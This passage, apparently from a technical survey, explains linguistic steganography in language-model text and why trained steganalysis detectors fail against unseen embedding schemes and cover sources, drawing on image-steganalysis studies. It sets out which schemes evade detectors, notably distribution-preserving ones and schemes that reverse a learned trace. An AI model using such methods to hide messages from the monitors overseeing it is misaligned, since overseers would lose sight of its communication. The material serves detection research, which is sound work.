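# Generalization of trained text-steganalysis classifiers to unseen embedding schemes

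## Hiding messages in generated text and training a classifier to find them

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary so that an onlooker does not notice it. Encryption keeps a message's content secret, but anyone can recognise an encrypted file, and a censor can block it without reading it. Hiding messages in text is called linguistic steganography, and trying to detect them is called linguistic steganalysis. The field has grown with language models that can write fluent text on demand. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*.

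Those 60 detection methods are classifiers. To build one, a developer collects texts with and without hidden messages, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. The examples have to come from hiding methods the developer knows about. A sender may use a different one, and it is far from clear that the classifier will still work.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard example of hidden messaging comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who described it in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and passes on only those that look open and harmless, so they must hide the plan in a letter that appears to be about something else. Simmons's warden could also forge and alter letters, but work on detecting messages hidden in text mostly assumes a monitor who only reads each message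 and decides whether to let it through.

A cover text is ordinary text with no hidden message, and a stegotext is text that carries one. The embedding scheme is the rule for choosing the stegotext's words based on the message's bits (its zeros and ones). The payload is the amount of hidden information, usually measured in bits per word. The key is whatever secret the sender and receiver share beforehand to hide and recover the message.

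Schemes differ in what they use as the key. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) treats the embedding scheme and the language model together as the key, since the receiver needs both. (The paper uses "cover text" for the text that contains the message, the opposite of the usage here.) Many newer schemes add a secret number that the sender and receiver use to generate the same pseudo-random sequence. The monitor has no key and sees one text at a time, but it only has to decide correctly whether the text contains a message, not recover the message.

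Older schemes edit an existing text. In synonym substitution, the sender and receiver share a list of word pairs in which one word stands for 0 and the other for 1, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. The sender swaps words until the text encodes the message. Such a text can hide very little data because most words have no synonym that fits the sentence. Ziegler and colleagues cite a figure of 2 bits per tweet. A scheme that generates the whole text can hide about ten times as much, which is one reason most recent work is about generated text.

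### How message bits choose the words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Normally, a program then draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. To hide a message, the sender uses the message bits in place of random numbers to choose the tokens. The receiver runs the same model on the same opening text, gets the same probabilities at every step, and can work out which bits led to which token.

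Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", and the model allows only four continuations.

| Next word | Model's probability | Fixed-length code | Resulting probability | Huffman code | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| cold | 0.25 | 01 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 |
| wet | 0.15 | 10 | 0.25 | 110 | 0.125 |
| grim | 0.10 | 11 | 0.25 | 111 | 0.125 |

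Fixed-length coding gives each of the four words a two-bit code. The sender takes the next two bits of the message and writes the word with that code. If the sender has first encrypted or compressed the message, it looks random, so all four pairs of bits are equally likely and each word appears a quarter of the time, even though the model gives "fine" a higher probability than the other words.

Huffman coding, a data compression method, does better by giving short codes to likely words. It joins the two least likely candidates ("wet" and "grim", together 0.25), joins that pair with "cold" to make 0.50, and then joins the result with "fine". Each join adds one bit to the codes of the words inside it, so "fine" gets one bit, "cold" gets two, and "wet" and "grim" get three each. With a random message, "fine" therefore turns up half the time, "cold" a quarter of the time, and "wet" and "grim"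 an eighth of the time each. "Fine" and "cold" keep the probabilities the model gave them, while "wet" becomes a little too rare and "grim" a little too common.

A detector can pick up these shifts. Over 1,000 positions like this one, the model would write "grim" about 100 times without a hidden message, compared with about 250 times under fixed-length coding and about 125 under Huffman coding. The usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical. Here it is roughly 0.26 bits per token for fixed-length coding and 0.007 for Huffman coding, although their payloads are similar, at 2 and 1.75 bits per token.

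Huffman coding looks nearly safe in this example because two of the four words happen to have probabilities that Huffman codes can produce exactly: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives a much worse case, in which the model is almost certain that the next token is "coli". Huffman coding assigns that token a one-bit code, so a random message will choose some other token half the time, even though hardly any other token makes sense there.

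*Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (Dai and Cai, 2019) proposed a way to limit the distortion that Huffman coding introduces. At each step, the scheme measures the gap between the language model's distribution and the one Huffman coding would produce. If the gap is too wide, it samples an ordinary token that hides nothing and tries again at the next step. The same message therefore needs a longer text.

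### Schemes that stay closer to the model

Arithmetic coding reduces the distortion. The sender divides a line from 0 to 1 into stretches of length 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 for the four words. The whole message, read as one long binary fraction, marks a point on the line, and the sender writes the word whose stretch contains that point. The sender then divides that stretch according to the next distribution, and repeats the process until the words identify the message. A random point lands in the stretch for "grim" a tenth of the time, which matches the word's probability. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without altering the model's probabilities, and measured a KL divergence of 0.00000004 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

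That is tiny but not zero, because a computer has to round, and the rounding matters more as the intervals shrink. Yan and Murawaki show the effect for a close relative of arithmetic coding. With a 16-bit message, a token's probability changes from 0.65 to 42,599/65,536. The difference is too small to notice at the first token, but it becomes noticeable after many rounds of narrowing.

Four later schemes often appear in tests of detectors. One of them, adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), sorts the candidate words into groups of equal total probability and uses message bits to choose the group. In the weather example, the first bit chooses between "fine" and the other three words, a second bit chooses between "cold" and the remaining two, and an ordinary random draw chooses between "wet" and "grim". All four words keep their probabilities because the probabilities divide evenly here, which is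 rare with real vocabularies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented ADG as provably secure in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, but Yan and Murawaki object that its grouping does not strictly preserve the model's distribution. Their objection seems right, since message bits choose the groups equally often even when the groups' probabilities differ slightly.

Meteor, also from 2021, works similarly to arithmetic coding but scrambles the message again at every step. According to *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026), it places message bits, masked with the shared key, in the random number that selects the token. Yan and Murawaki count Meteor too among the schemes that slightly distort the distribution.

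iMEC and Discop, both from 2023, avoid the distortion. iMEC builds a coupling, which is a joint table of probabilities for messages and words whose totals in one direction match the random message and in the other match the language model. Discop makes several copies of the distribution, shifted against each other along the line from 0 to 1. The message selects a copy, and a random number known to both sides then selects the word from that copy. Every copy contains the same words with the same probabilities, so the choice of copy leaves no mark on how often each word appears. When two copies would give the same word, Discop has to hide fewer bits at that step.

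Schemes of this last kind are distribution-preserving, meaning that their stegotexts follow the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, so a monitor comparing the two has no statistical difference to detect. These schemes used to be slower and carry smaller payloads than others, but this is largely no longer true. Yan and Murawaki report that their distribution-preserving scheme uses around 100% of the randomness available from the model and hides up to 1,554 bits per second with GPT-2.

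### Training a detector

Human readers are poor at detecting this sort of text. Ziegler and colleagues showed crowdworkers the opening of a news story and a candidate next sentence, and asked whether the sentence was a likely continuation. At 1 bit per word, the workers accepted sentences generated with Huffman coding and arithmetic coding about as often as the real one. Any remaining difference is in frequencies, which a program can count much better than a person can.

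The detector computes a score for each text and labels it a stegotext if the score reaches a threshold, and a cover text otherwise. To train it, researchers usually take sentences from a public collection as cover texts. They then generate stegotexts by giving the opening words of those sentences to a language model with an embedding scheme attached. Because they know the source of each text, they don't have to label them by hand. *TS-CNN* (2018), an early detector, came with a training collection of 216,000 texts of various lengths and payloads.

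*TS-RNN* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one such detector, based on the idea that hidden bits disturb the probability of each word given the words around it. The detector converts each word into a list of 256 numbers and feeds these lists in order into a recurrent network, a type of neural network that keeps a running summary of what it has read so far. One version reads the text in both directions. An output layer then turns the final summary into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for classifying the text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares this number with the true label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, using thousands of examples.

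On the news test data, the bidirectional version labelled 91.5% of texts correctly at 1 bit per word and 99.0% at 5 bits per word. On tweets, it labelled 79.1% and 94.3% correctly at the same payloads. Yang and colleagues concluded that a higher payload damages the text more and so makes detection easier.

The effect of hiding more bits per word on detection accuracy depends on the scheme. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) collects results for the same recurrent detector on film reviews under two hiding methods. With a 2017 method by Fang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 91.0% at 1 bit per word to 97.3% at 3 bits. With the fixed-length version of RNN-Stega, a 2019 method, it fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

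A plausible reason is how the two methods choose words. Fang's method randomly splits the vocabulary into bins, uses the message bits to select a bin, and takes the most likely word from it, so more bins force it to use more unlikely words. RNN-Stega chooses from a short list of the words the model rates most likely. At 1 bit per word the list has two words, and the text is suspiciously predictable. At 3 bits it has eight, and the text looks more varied, as human writing is. The same detector may therefore rely on unlikely words to detect Fang's method and on predictable text to detect RNN-Stega.

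Later detectors differ mostly in how much they learn about language before training on stegotexts. In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021) first trained a recurrent network to predict text, then fine-tuned it on labelled cover texts and stegotexts. It detected more stegotexts and learned considerably faster than a network that started from random weights.

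BERT, a language model that Google researchers trained on a large body of text to fill in missing words, takes the same idea further. Others can fine-tune it for nearly any classification task. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a detector built on BERT reached 97.2% on news text at 1 bit per word under Fang's method, against 91.5% for the recurrent detector. It did no better on tweets at the same payload (78.6% against 79.1%), perhaps because a tweet with so few hidden bits gives any detector little evidence. Detectors of this type are also slow. In one timing on tweets, a BERT-based method took about 54 seconds, while the recurrent one took just over one second.

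The newest detectors use large language models. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models to label texts and report that the tuned models beat older detectors by a wide margin. They also argue that these models generalize across subject areas well enough to make a generic detector possible. In a separate study, Bai and several of the same colleagues put up to 32 labelled examples in ChatGPT's prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. Little such work exists so far. Yan and colleagues list only five detection methods that suit large language models.

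### Counting the errors

Published accuracy figures are easy to misread, and the trouble is mostly about how rare hidden messages are. A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Write TP for the number of stegotexts it flags, FN for the stegotexts it misses, FP for the cover texts it flags by mistake, and TN for the cover texts it lets through. Then:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
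- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), which many papers call recall
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and detection rate in one number

A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, tested on 1,000 stegotexts and 1,000 cover texts, would flag 900 of the stegotexts and 50 of the cover texts. These results would be good enough for a respectable paper, with an accuracy of 92.5%, an F1 of 0.92, and about 95% of alarms correct.

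If the same detector monitors a channel with 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are stegotexts, it catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 messages. Only about one alarm in 556 is correct, and F1 falls to 0.004. Accuracy rises to 95%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 suit test sets in which the two kinds of text are roughly balanced. Real traffic is presumably far from balanced.

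The 5% false-alarm rate in this example is a fair assumption. The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report for their simpler, one-directional network on news text imply a false-alarm rate of nearly 9% at 1 bit per word and about 1.2% at 5 bits per word, if half of their test texts were cover texts. Even the lower rate would mean about 12,000 false alarms per million messages. For at least half of its alarms in the example to be correct, the detector could flag no more than one cover text in 11,000.

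A monitor can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more stegotexts. How many more depends on how far apart the scores of stegotexts and ordinary texts lie, and those scores depend on what the detector learned in training. In the weather example, a detector trained only on fixed-length stegotexts will learn that "wet" is too common in them, at 25% instead of 15%. This clue is misleading for Huffman stegotexts, where "wet" is too rare, at 12.5%, and it doesn't help with ADG, which leaves the frequency of "wet" unchanged. Real detectors combine thousands of such clues, and some may well carry over from one scheme to another. A detector is useful against a scheme missing from its training examples only if enough of them do.

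## When the embedding scheme differs from those in training

### What counts as a new scheme

Scheme mismatch occurs when a detector classifies stegotexts from an embedding scheme absent from its training data. For example, a monitor might train a detector on Huffman stegotexts while the sender uses ADG. The topic, language model and payload can all be the same as in training, but a different rule turns the message bits into words.

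A sender can also keep the scheme and change the key, the payload or the language model. A new key should make no difference, because in most schemes that have a key, any key scrambles the message into bits that look random. The same message then yields a different text, but word frequencies over many texts stay the same. Training sets usually allow for changes of key. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, assume the monitor knows the scheme and the approximate payload but not the key, and they hide each training message under a new random key.

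Fang's method is a partial exception if the sender and receiver treat its random split of the vocabulary into bins as part of the key. A detector trained on one split could learn which words that split favours, but that knowledge would be useless against a new split. Training on many splits should fix this.

Changing the payload changes the trace, meaning the statistical difference between stegotexts and cover texts. Often the trace only gets stronger or weaker, but it can also change direction. For example, RNN-Stega texts are suspiciously predictable at 1 bit per word and much more varied at 3 bits. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías give a change of payload as their example of "stego source mismatch", but some papers use the term for a change of scheme. A failure attributed to stego source mismatch could therefore come from a change in either payload or scheme.

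A new language model changes part of the trace left by embedding. Fixed-length coding still makes all its candidate words equally common, but the model's preferred word may change, for example from "fine" to "cold". A detector that learned to look for too few uses of "fine" would then check the wrong word. The change would not affect a detector that learned to look for too few uses of whichever word the model prefers. If the cover texts in training came from human writers, the detector will also have learned some of the old model's word patterns, which the new model may not share.

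### A clue that points the wrong way

Training rewards a detector for using any difference between the stegotexts and cover texts in its training set. Another embedding scheme may change the text in a different way, or even in the opposite direction.

In the weather example, the rare words, "wet" and "grim", together make up 0.25 of the words in cover text and 0.50 under fixed-length coding. Suppose a detector has learned from fixed-length stegotexts to measure this share and flags a text when it exceeds 0.375, halfway between the two values. Each text has 100 words, chosen independently, so the detector flags any text with 38 or more rare words. The sender then switches to a scheme that uses only the two most likely words, "fine" and "cold".

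| Type of text | Share of rare words | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cover text | 0.25 | just under 0.3% |
| Fixed-length coding | 0.50 | about 99% |
| Two likeliest words only | 0 | none |
| Huffman coding | 0.25 | just under 0.3% |

The detector works very well against fixed-length coding but fails against the two-word scheme. It learned that stegotexts have too many rare words, so it gives the lowest possible score to a text from the two-word scheme, which has none. It does this even though such a text is highly suspicious, since a 100-word cover text would contain no rare words only about once in three trillion times.

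Huffman coding evades this detector for another reason. Its errors on "wet" and "grim" are opposite and cancel in the total that the detector measures, so the detector flags Huffman stegotexts exactly as often as cover texts. The embedding still leaves a trace, but in a quantity that this detector doesn't measure.

The two-word scheme could be fixed-length coding with one-bit codes. If so, only the payload has changed, and the detector fails just as badly.

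### Perplexity in real stegotexts

Real schemes show the same reversal in perplexity, a common measure of how predictable a text is. To compute it, a language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if each token were drawn from 50 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

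Bai and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on each of three collections (tweets, movie texts and news) and used the copies to generate stegotexts with three schemes. They sampled 10,000 natural sentences and 10,000 stegotexts per scheme from each collection, and measured these average perplexities:

| Collection | Natural text | Huffman coding | Arithmetic coding | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 946 | 635 | 1,016 | 1,100 |
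| Movies | 254 | 119 | 262 | 256 |
| News | 254 | 110 | 242 | 249 |

Huffman stegotexts are much more predictable than natural text in all three collections, probably because the scheme chose from a short list of likely words. A detector trained on Huffman tweets could do well by flagging predictable tweets. The same rule would tend to flag natural tweets rather than ADG tweets, because ADG tweets are less predictable on average.

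The reversal is clear only for tweets. For movies and news, ADG's perplexity is within about 2% of natural text's, so a detector that relied on perplexity would be almost unable to distinguish them, rather than systematically wrong. Arithmetic coding has slightly higher perplexity than natural text for tweets and movies and slightly lower perplexity for news. Whether a weak trace raises or lowers perplexity can therefore depend on the kind of text as well as on the scheme.

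These are averages, which a few very odd sentences can raise a lot. Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. Elsewhere in their paper, Bai and colleagues give perplexities of about 1,060 for the movie collection and 958 for news, without explaining why these differ from the values above. It is therefore safer to compare numbers within a row than to rely on their absolute size. Bai and colleagues also warn that perplexity is not a definitive measure of text quality.

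Trained detectors use many clues besides perplexity, but Huffman coding, the scheme with the most unusual perplexity in the table, was also the easiest for one such detector to detect. In the same paper, the bidirectional recurrent detector of Yang and colleagues, trained and tested on one scheme at a time, correctly labelled 81% of movie texts for Huffman coding and 72% for each of arithmetic coding and ADG.

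### Why no single test is best

More training data wouldn't help the rare-word detector, because counting rare words is already the best possible test for fixed-length coding when a detector's only input is whether each word is rare.

This follows from a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x among cover texts, and q(x) its probability under one particular scheme. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that flags texts whose likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is above some threshold has the highest detection rate.

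Fixed-length coding makes a rare word twice as likely as in cover text (0.50 against 0.25) and a common word two-thirds as likely (0.50 against 0.75). For a text with k rare words out of 100, the likelihood ratio is therefore

2^k × (2/3)^(100 − k).

It rises with every rare word and passes 1 between 36 and 37 of them, so the best test is to count rare words and flag texts with many.

For the two-word scheme, a single rare word makes the ratio zero, because the scheme never produces one. A text with no rare words has a ratio of (4/3)^100, or about three trillion. The best test against this scheme flags only texts with no rare words. No text can trigger both this test and the one for fixed-length coding, so no single test is the best against both schemes.

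Nobody knows the probability of a real text x among cover texts, p(x), or among stegotexts, q(x), but a trained classifier estimates a score equivalent to their ratio from examples. With equal numbers of cover texts and stegotexts in training, the ideal score is q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which increases with the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Here q is the distribution of stegotexts from the mixture of schemes in the training set, so a scheme missing from that mixture has no influence on the score.

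Training on a broader mixture of schemes can help a great deal. Suppose half the training stegotexts come from fixed-length coding and half from the two-word scheme. The likelihood ratio is then the average of the two schemes' ratios, and it exceeds 1 for texts with 38 or more rare words and for texts with none. A detector that flags exactly these texts catches about 99% of the fixed-length stegotexts and all of the two-word ones, with almost no additional false alarms. It still misses Huffman coding, because to catch that it would have to count "wet" and "grim" separately, which its training did not require.

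Schemes that all raise the share of rare words are an exception to the rule that different schemes need different tests. Counting rare words is the best test against each of them, and only the best threshold may differ. If a milder scheme raises the share from 0.25 to 0.35, the detector with its threshold at 38 would catch about 30% of that scheme's stegotexts without retraining. A detector trained on the milder scheme would have a threshold of about 30 rare words and catch nearly all fixed-length stegotexts, but it would also flag about 15% of cover texts. Transfer therefore works better from a weak trace to a strong one of the same kind than in the opposite direction, though the false alarms could make a detector trained on the weak trace impractical.

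A monitor who expects several schemes can also try to do as well as possible on the scheme the detector handles worst. In *Detection of Diversified Stego Sources with CNNs*, Butora and Fridrich describe an earlier image detector that does this at a fixed false-alarm rate. The method assumes that hiding a message changes the average of the detector's measurements but not their spread. Butora and Fridrich could not use it because this assumption failed for some of the schemes they studied. Even when the assumption holds, the worst-case guarantee covers only the schemes on the monitor's list.

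### Targeted and universal detectors for images

Researchers who look for hidden messages in images have dealt with this problem for about two decades. They distinguish targeted detectors, which are built for one known scheme, from universal or "blind" detectors, which are meant to detect any scheme. But many universal detectors learn from labelled examples of particular schemes, so they are not fully universal.

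One approach is to give the detector a class for each scheme. In *Multi-class blind steganalysis for JPEG images*, Pevný and Fridrich (2006) described each image with 23 numerical features and trained on cover images and on images with messages of three different lengths. They combined several support vector machines, each of which finds a boundary between two classes, into a classifier that identifies the program used to hide the message. Banoci, Broda and colleagues instead trained a detector with a single scheme of their own and presented it as universal, for both established and newly developed schemes.

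A detector with a class for every known scheme can still miss an unknown one. Butora and Fridrich describe a later multi-class detector that missed a scheme called −F5. The original F5 scheme hides bits by moving certain numbers in a JPEG file towards zero, and −F5 moves them away from zero instead. A detector made for −F5 finds it easily, but the multi-class detector had learned from F5 and other known schemes. This is a real case of the problem in the rare-word example. The failure led the researchers to try one-class detectors, which were better at detecting unknown schemes but less reliable on known ones.

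Butora and Fridrich's 2019 study used a modern neural network to measure the effect of unseen schemes. They used small greyscale images, 14,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and paired each with a version containing a message. They chose a fairly large payload, 0.4 bits per pixel, because detecting many schemes at once is hard.

The study covered seven schemes. Four recent designs (HILL, WOW, S-UNIWARD and MiPOD) adapt to the content of the image, as do HUGO and Edge-Adaptive steganography (EA). LSB matching does not. The main detector had two outputs, "cover" and "any scheme". For each test, Butora and Fridrich compared it with a dedicated detector trained on the tested scheme, with both set to the same false-alarm rate.

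| Unseen scheme | Schemes in training | Missed | Missed by dedicated detector | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | HILL, S-UNIWARD, MiPOD | 8.9% | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| S-UNIWARD | HILL, WOW, MiPOD | 12.3% | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| MiPOD | HILL, WOW, S-UNIWARD | 20.3% | 16.6% | 13.7% |
| HILL | WOW, S-UNIWARD, MiPOD | 26.2% | 16.6% | 12.0% |
| LSB matching | all four of the above | 26.1% | 0.02% | 13.9% |
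| EA | the four and LSB matching | 22.2% | 0.8% | 11.5% |
| HUGO | the four and LSB matching | 56.3% | 11.7% | 11.5% |

Detectors transferred quite well among the four recent schemes. A detector trained without one of them missed 4 to 10 percentage points more of that scheme's images than a dedicated detector. All four adapt their changes to the image, so they probably leave similar traces.

The result for LSB matching is more surprising. It is the easiest scheme for a dedicated detector to catch, yet a network trained on four harder schemes missed more than a quarter of the samples that used it. LSB matching leaves a large trace, but that trace evidently differs from those the network had learned to recognise. Adding LSB matching to the training set reduced the miss rate to 4.3%.

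Adding schemes to the training set didn't always improve detection of an unseen one. The network trained on HILL, S-UNIWARD and MiPOD missed 16.7% of LSB matching samples, and adding WOW raised this to 26.1%. A slightly lower false-alarm rate and chance differences between training runs may each explain part of the increase. The network trained on HILL, WOW and MiPOD missed 54.7%. A monitor could hardly have predicted these miss rates, which is a good reason to test on several held-out schemes instead of one.

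Butora and Fridrich also trained a network with a separate class for each scheme, and counted an image as detected if the network assigned it to any scheme. This version had fewer false alarms, and they considered it the best of their designs, but it was no better at recognising new schemes. When trained on five schemes, without EA or HUGO, it missed 31.3% of EA images and 67.4% of HUGO images, with 5.9% false alarms. Training on all seven reduced the misses to 8.3% for EA and 20.2% for HUGO, with 6.4% false alarms, which shows that the network could detect most images from both schemes once it had examples of them.

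The network's class labels are also unreliable for schemes it was not trained on. The five-scheme version had no class for EA and labelled about 23% of EA images as MiPOD, 20% as S-UNIWARD and 13% as LSB matching. An investigator who trusted these labels would look for the wrong hiding program.

The network trained on all seven known schemes missed only 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points more of each scheme's images than a dedicated detector did. Training it from random weights failed until Butora and Fridrich doubled the number of images it processed at a time. They also fed the features of several single-scheme networks into a new classifier, which did worse. One such combination, trained on the four recent schemes, missed 59.8% of LSB matching images even though it flagged 25.4% of cover images.

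These results come from one narrow collection of images and one payload. Butora and Fridrich expected an unknown payload to be less of a problem than an unknown scheme, because in preliminary experiments a detector trained on a medium payload did about as well as one trained on the right mixture of payloads. They expected images from a different source to be a serious problem.

### When a detector should transfer

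The error rates for images don't apply to generated text. An image scheme makes tiny changes to an existing picture, whereas a generative text scheme writes the whole stegotext. This could make transfer easier in text. When the cover texts are human writing and every stegotext comes from a language model, stegotexts from different schemes share the marks of machine writing, and a detector can rely on those marks without learning anything about hidden messages.

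Arithmetic coding and ADG both stay close to the language model's probabilities, so much of what separates their output from human text should come from the model itself. A detector trained on one scheme should then work on the other. Bai and colleagues report almost no loss in performance between the two for one of their fine-tuned models.

Transfer also looks promising between schemes that distort word choice in the same direction. Fang's method with many bins makes a model use too many unlikely words, and so does fixed-length coding with a long candidate list. A detector that has learned this pattern from one scheme has a reasonable chance of detecting the other, especially if the new scheme distorts the text more.

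A classifier is much less likely to generalize from fixed-length coding with a long list to Huffman coding with a short one, since the Huffman texts may be more predictable than natural writing. Using a large language model as the detector would not necessarily avoid this problem. Bai and colleagues found that the stegotexts their fine-tuned models missed tended to be short and extremely fluent, and they concluded that the models rely partly on how fluent and sensible a text is. A new scheme that produces fluent text would therefore remove one of the clues such a detector uses.

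Distribution-preserving schemes such as iMEC and Discop are the limiting case. A detector may still recognize their output as machine-written when the cover texts are written by humans. If the cover texts come from the same language model under the same settings, the likelihood ratio between stego and cover text is 1 for every text, and training on other schemes cannot help.

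## When the ordinary text differs from that in training

### Two mismatches that can occur separately

A detector learns from both cover texts and stegotexts, so it can also fail when the cover texts change, even if the sender uses a familiar scheme. Cover-source mismatch occurs when the cover texts in use come from a different source than those in training, for example when a monitor trains a detector on news articles and then runs it on tweets.

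Either mismatch can occur without the other. For a detector trained on news articles and Huffman stegotexts, there are four cases:

| | The channel carries news | The channel carries tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The sender uses Huffman coding | No mismatch | Cover-source mismatch |
| The sender uses ADG | Scheme mismatch | Both |

Suppose an experiment compares only the top left case with the bottom right one, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The drop may come from the switch to ADG, the switch to tweets, or both. Only testing the other two cases would show which.

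*H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026), a paper on finding messages in compressed video, includes a "cover-source mismatch" test in which the training videos are 1080p and use two embedding schemes, while the test videos are 480p and use two others. The paper's new detector does better than older ones on this test, but the result doesn't show whether it copes better with the new resolution or with the new schemes.

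Reporting false alarms and missed stegotexts separately would help a little in distinguishing the effect of a new cover source from that of a new embedding scheme. A cover text contains no message, so the scheme can't affect how often a given detector flags cover texts. If false alarms rise at the same threshold, the new cover source must be responsible. A rise in missed stegotexts could come from either change. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error rose.

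Most of the evidence on cover-source mismatch comes from images, where researchers have studied it much more than scheme mismatch. *UNCOVER*, a paper from a European research project of the same name, lists scheme mismatch (as "stego-source mismatch") among the issues that matter in real investigations but that researchers have mostly ignored.

### Cameras, processing and two contests

Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, trace the problem to a 2006 experiment in which a detector trained on pictures from one camera did far worse on pictures from another. The problem came up again in BOSS, a public contest in detecting hidden messages, where detectors did much worse on test images the organisers had added from a camera absent from the training set. But those images had also been JPEG-compressed twice, and the others only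 once, so the camera was not necessarily the cause.

Kodovský, Sedighi and Fridrich's *Study of cover source mismatch in steganalysis* (2014) concentrated on differences between cameras. According to Giboulot and colleagues, its results incidentally showed that the processing pipeline matters more. The pipeline consists of the steps that turn raw sensor data into a finished picture, such as reconstructing colours, removing noise, sharpening and compressing. It matters because image schemes hide bits in faint noise, which these steps change while leaving the scene recognisable.

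A larger study, Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020), in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*, separated two reasons for a high error rate. One is the difficulty of the source itself, measured by training and testing on the same source. The other is the inconsistency between two sources, which later papers call regret:

regret(s, t) = error(train on s, test on t) − error(train on t, test on t).

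If a detector has a 30% error rate on a new source, and a detector trained on that source has a 25% error rate, then the mismatch accounts for only 5 percentage points. The study used older detectors, built on hand-designed features, and concluded that the image properties that matter most are the camera sensor, the light sensitivity setting (ISO) and the processing pipeline.

For a while, neural networks seemed to have solved this problem. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues, 2015) called its networks "naturally robust" to the mismatch, but every message was hidden with the same key, which weakens the scheme and probably gave the networks a repeated pattern that was the same for every camera. The second image collection came from new cameras but was converted with the same script as the first, so its processing was much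 the same. Neural detectors later also did very well in the two ALASKA contests, whose organisers had deliberately collected images from many cameras and processing pipelines.

In 2022, Giboulot and colleagues tested whether the problem still existed. For each image source, they used 10,000 small greyscale images and a copy of each with a hidden message. They trained on 70% of these and tested on the rest, always with the same embedding scheme (J-UNIWARD) and the same modern network. The table gives error rates for pictures from a single Canon camera, which differ in how software reconstructed the colours. The Amaze images also went through different software with its own default settings.

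| Trained on | Tested on bilinear | Tested on PPG | Tested on Amaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.1% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| PPG | 30.1% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Amaze | 34.2% | 28.5% | 16.8% |
| Mixture of all pipelines | 0.1% | 5.3% | 22.8% |

The error here is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates, so random guessing would give 50%. A detector that was almost perfect on bilinear images was therefore useless on PPG images, even though the camera, scenes and embedding scheme were the same.

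Changing the camera also increased errors, more in one direction than the other. A detector trained on pictures from a low-noise Nikon had an error rate of 1.6% on that camera's pictures and 44.3% on those from a noisier Canon. The detector trained on the Canon had an error rate of 14.6% on the Nikon pictures. Image content mattered less than the processing pipeline. Training on smooth images and testing on heavily textured ones, or the reverse, added at most about 12 percentage points to the error rate when the pipeline was fixed, while changing the pipeline added up to 32 points in the same experiment.

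These figures may understate the errors a monitor would face. For each test, the researchers calculated the error at the threshold that worked best on the test images, which a monitor can't find without labelled images from the new source. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2022) gives error rates for the detector's own decisions. A detector trained on images without noise removal had an error rate of 5% on such images and 77% on images with strong noise removal. The second rate is much worse than guessing, so what the detector had learned was misleading, as in the earlier example of a detector that counts rare words and meets a scheme that produces none.

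### Four remedies for images

**Training on a mixture of sources.** Training on a mixture can work well, as the last row of the table shows. The mixture contained no more images than the other training sets, yet it added at most 6 points of error for any of the three sources. In the test with five cameras, it added 0.9 to 3.6 points. Older detectors needed many more images to benefit from a mixture.

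However, the mixture included every pipeline in the test. The result shows that one network can learn several sources, but it provides little evidence about how a network would handle a source it has never encountered. Giboulot and colleagues caution that pipelines outside the laboratory may be too varied for a monitor to cover easily.

**Choosing a small set of sources that covers the rest.** If a monitor can't include every source, it needs to know which ones to choose. Abecidan and colleagues took 1,115 raw images from one camera model and processed them in 243 ways, using three settings for each of five operations. They trained a simple detector on each version and tested it on all the others. Their selection method then works as follows:

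1. Set a limit on the regret, such as 10 points.
2. For each source, list all the sources on which its detector stays within the limit.
3. Select the source with the longest list, and remove everything on it from the other lists.
4. Repeat the third step until every source is covered.

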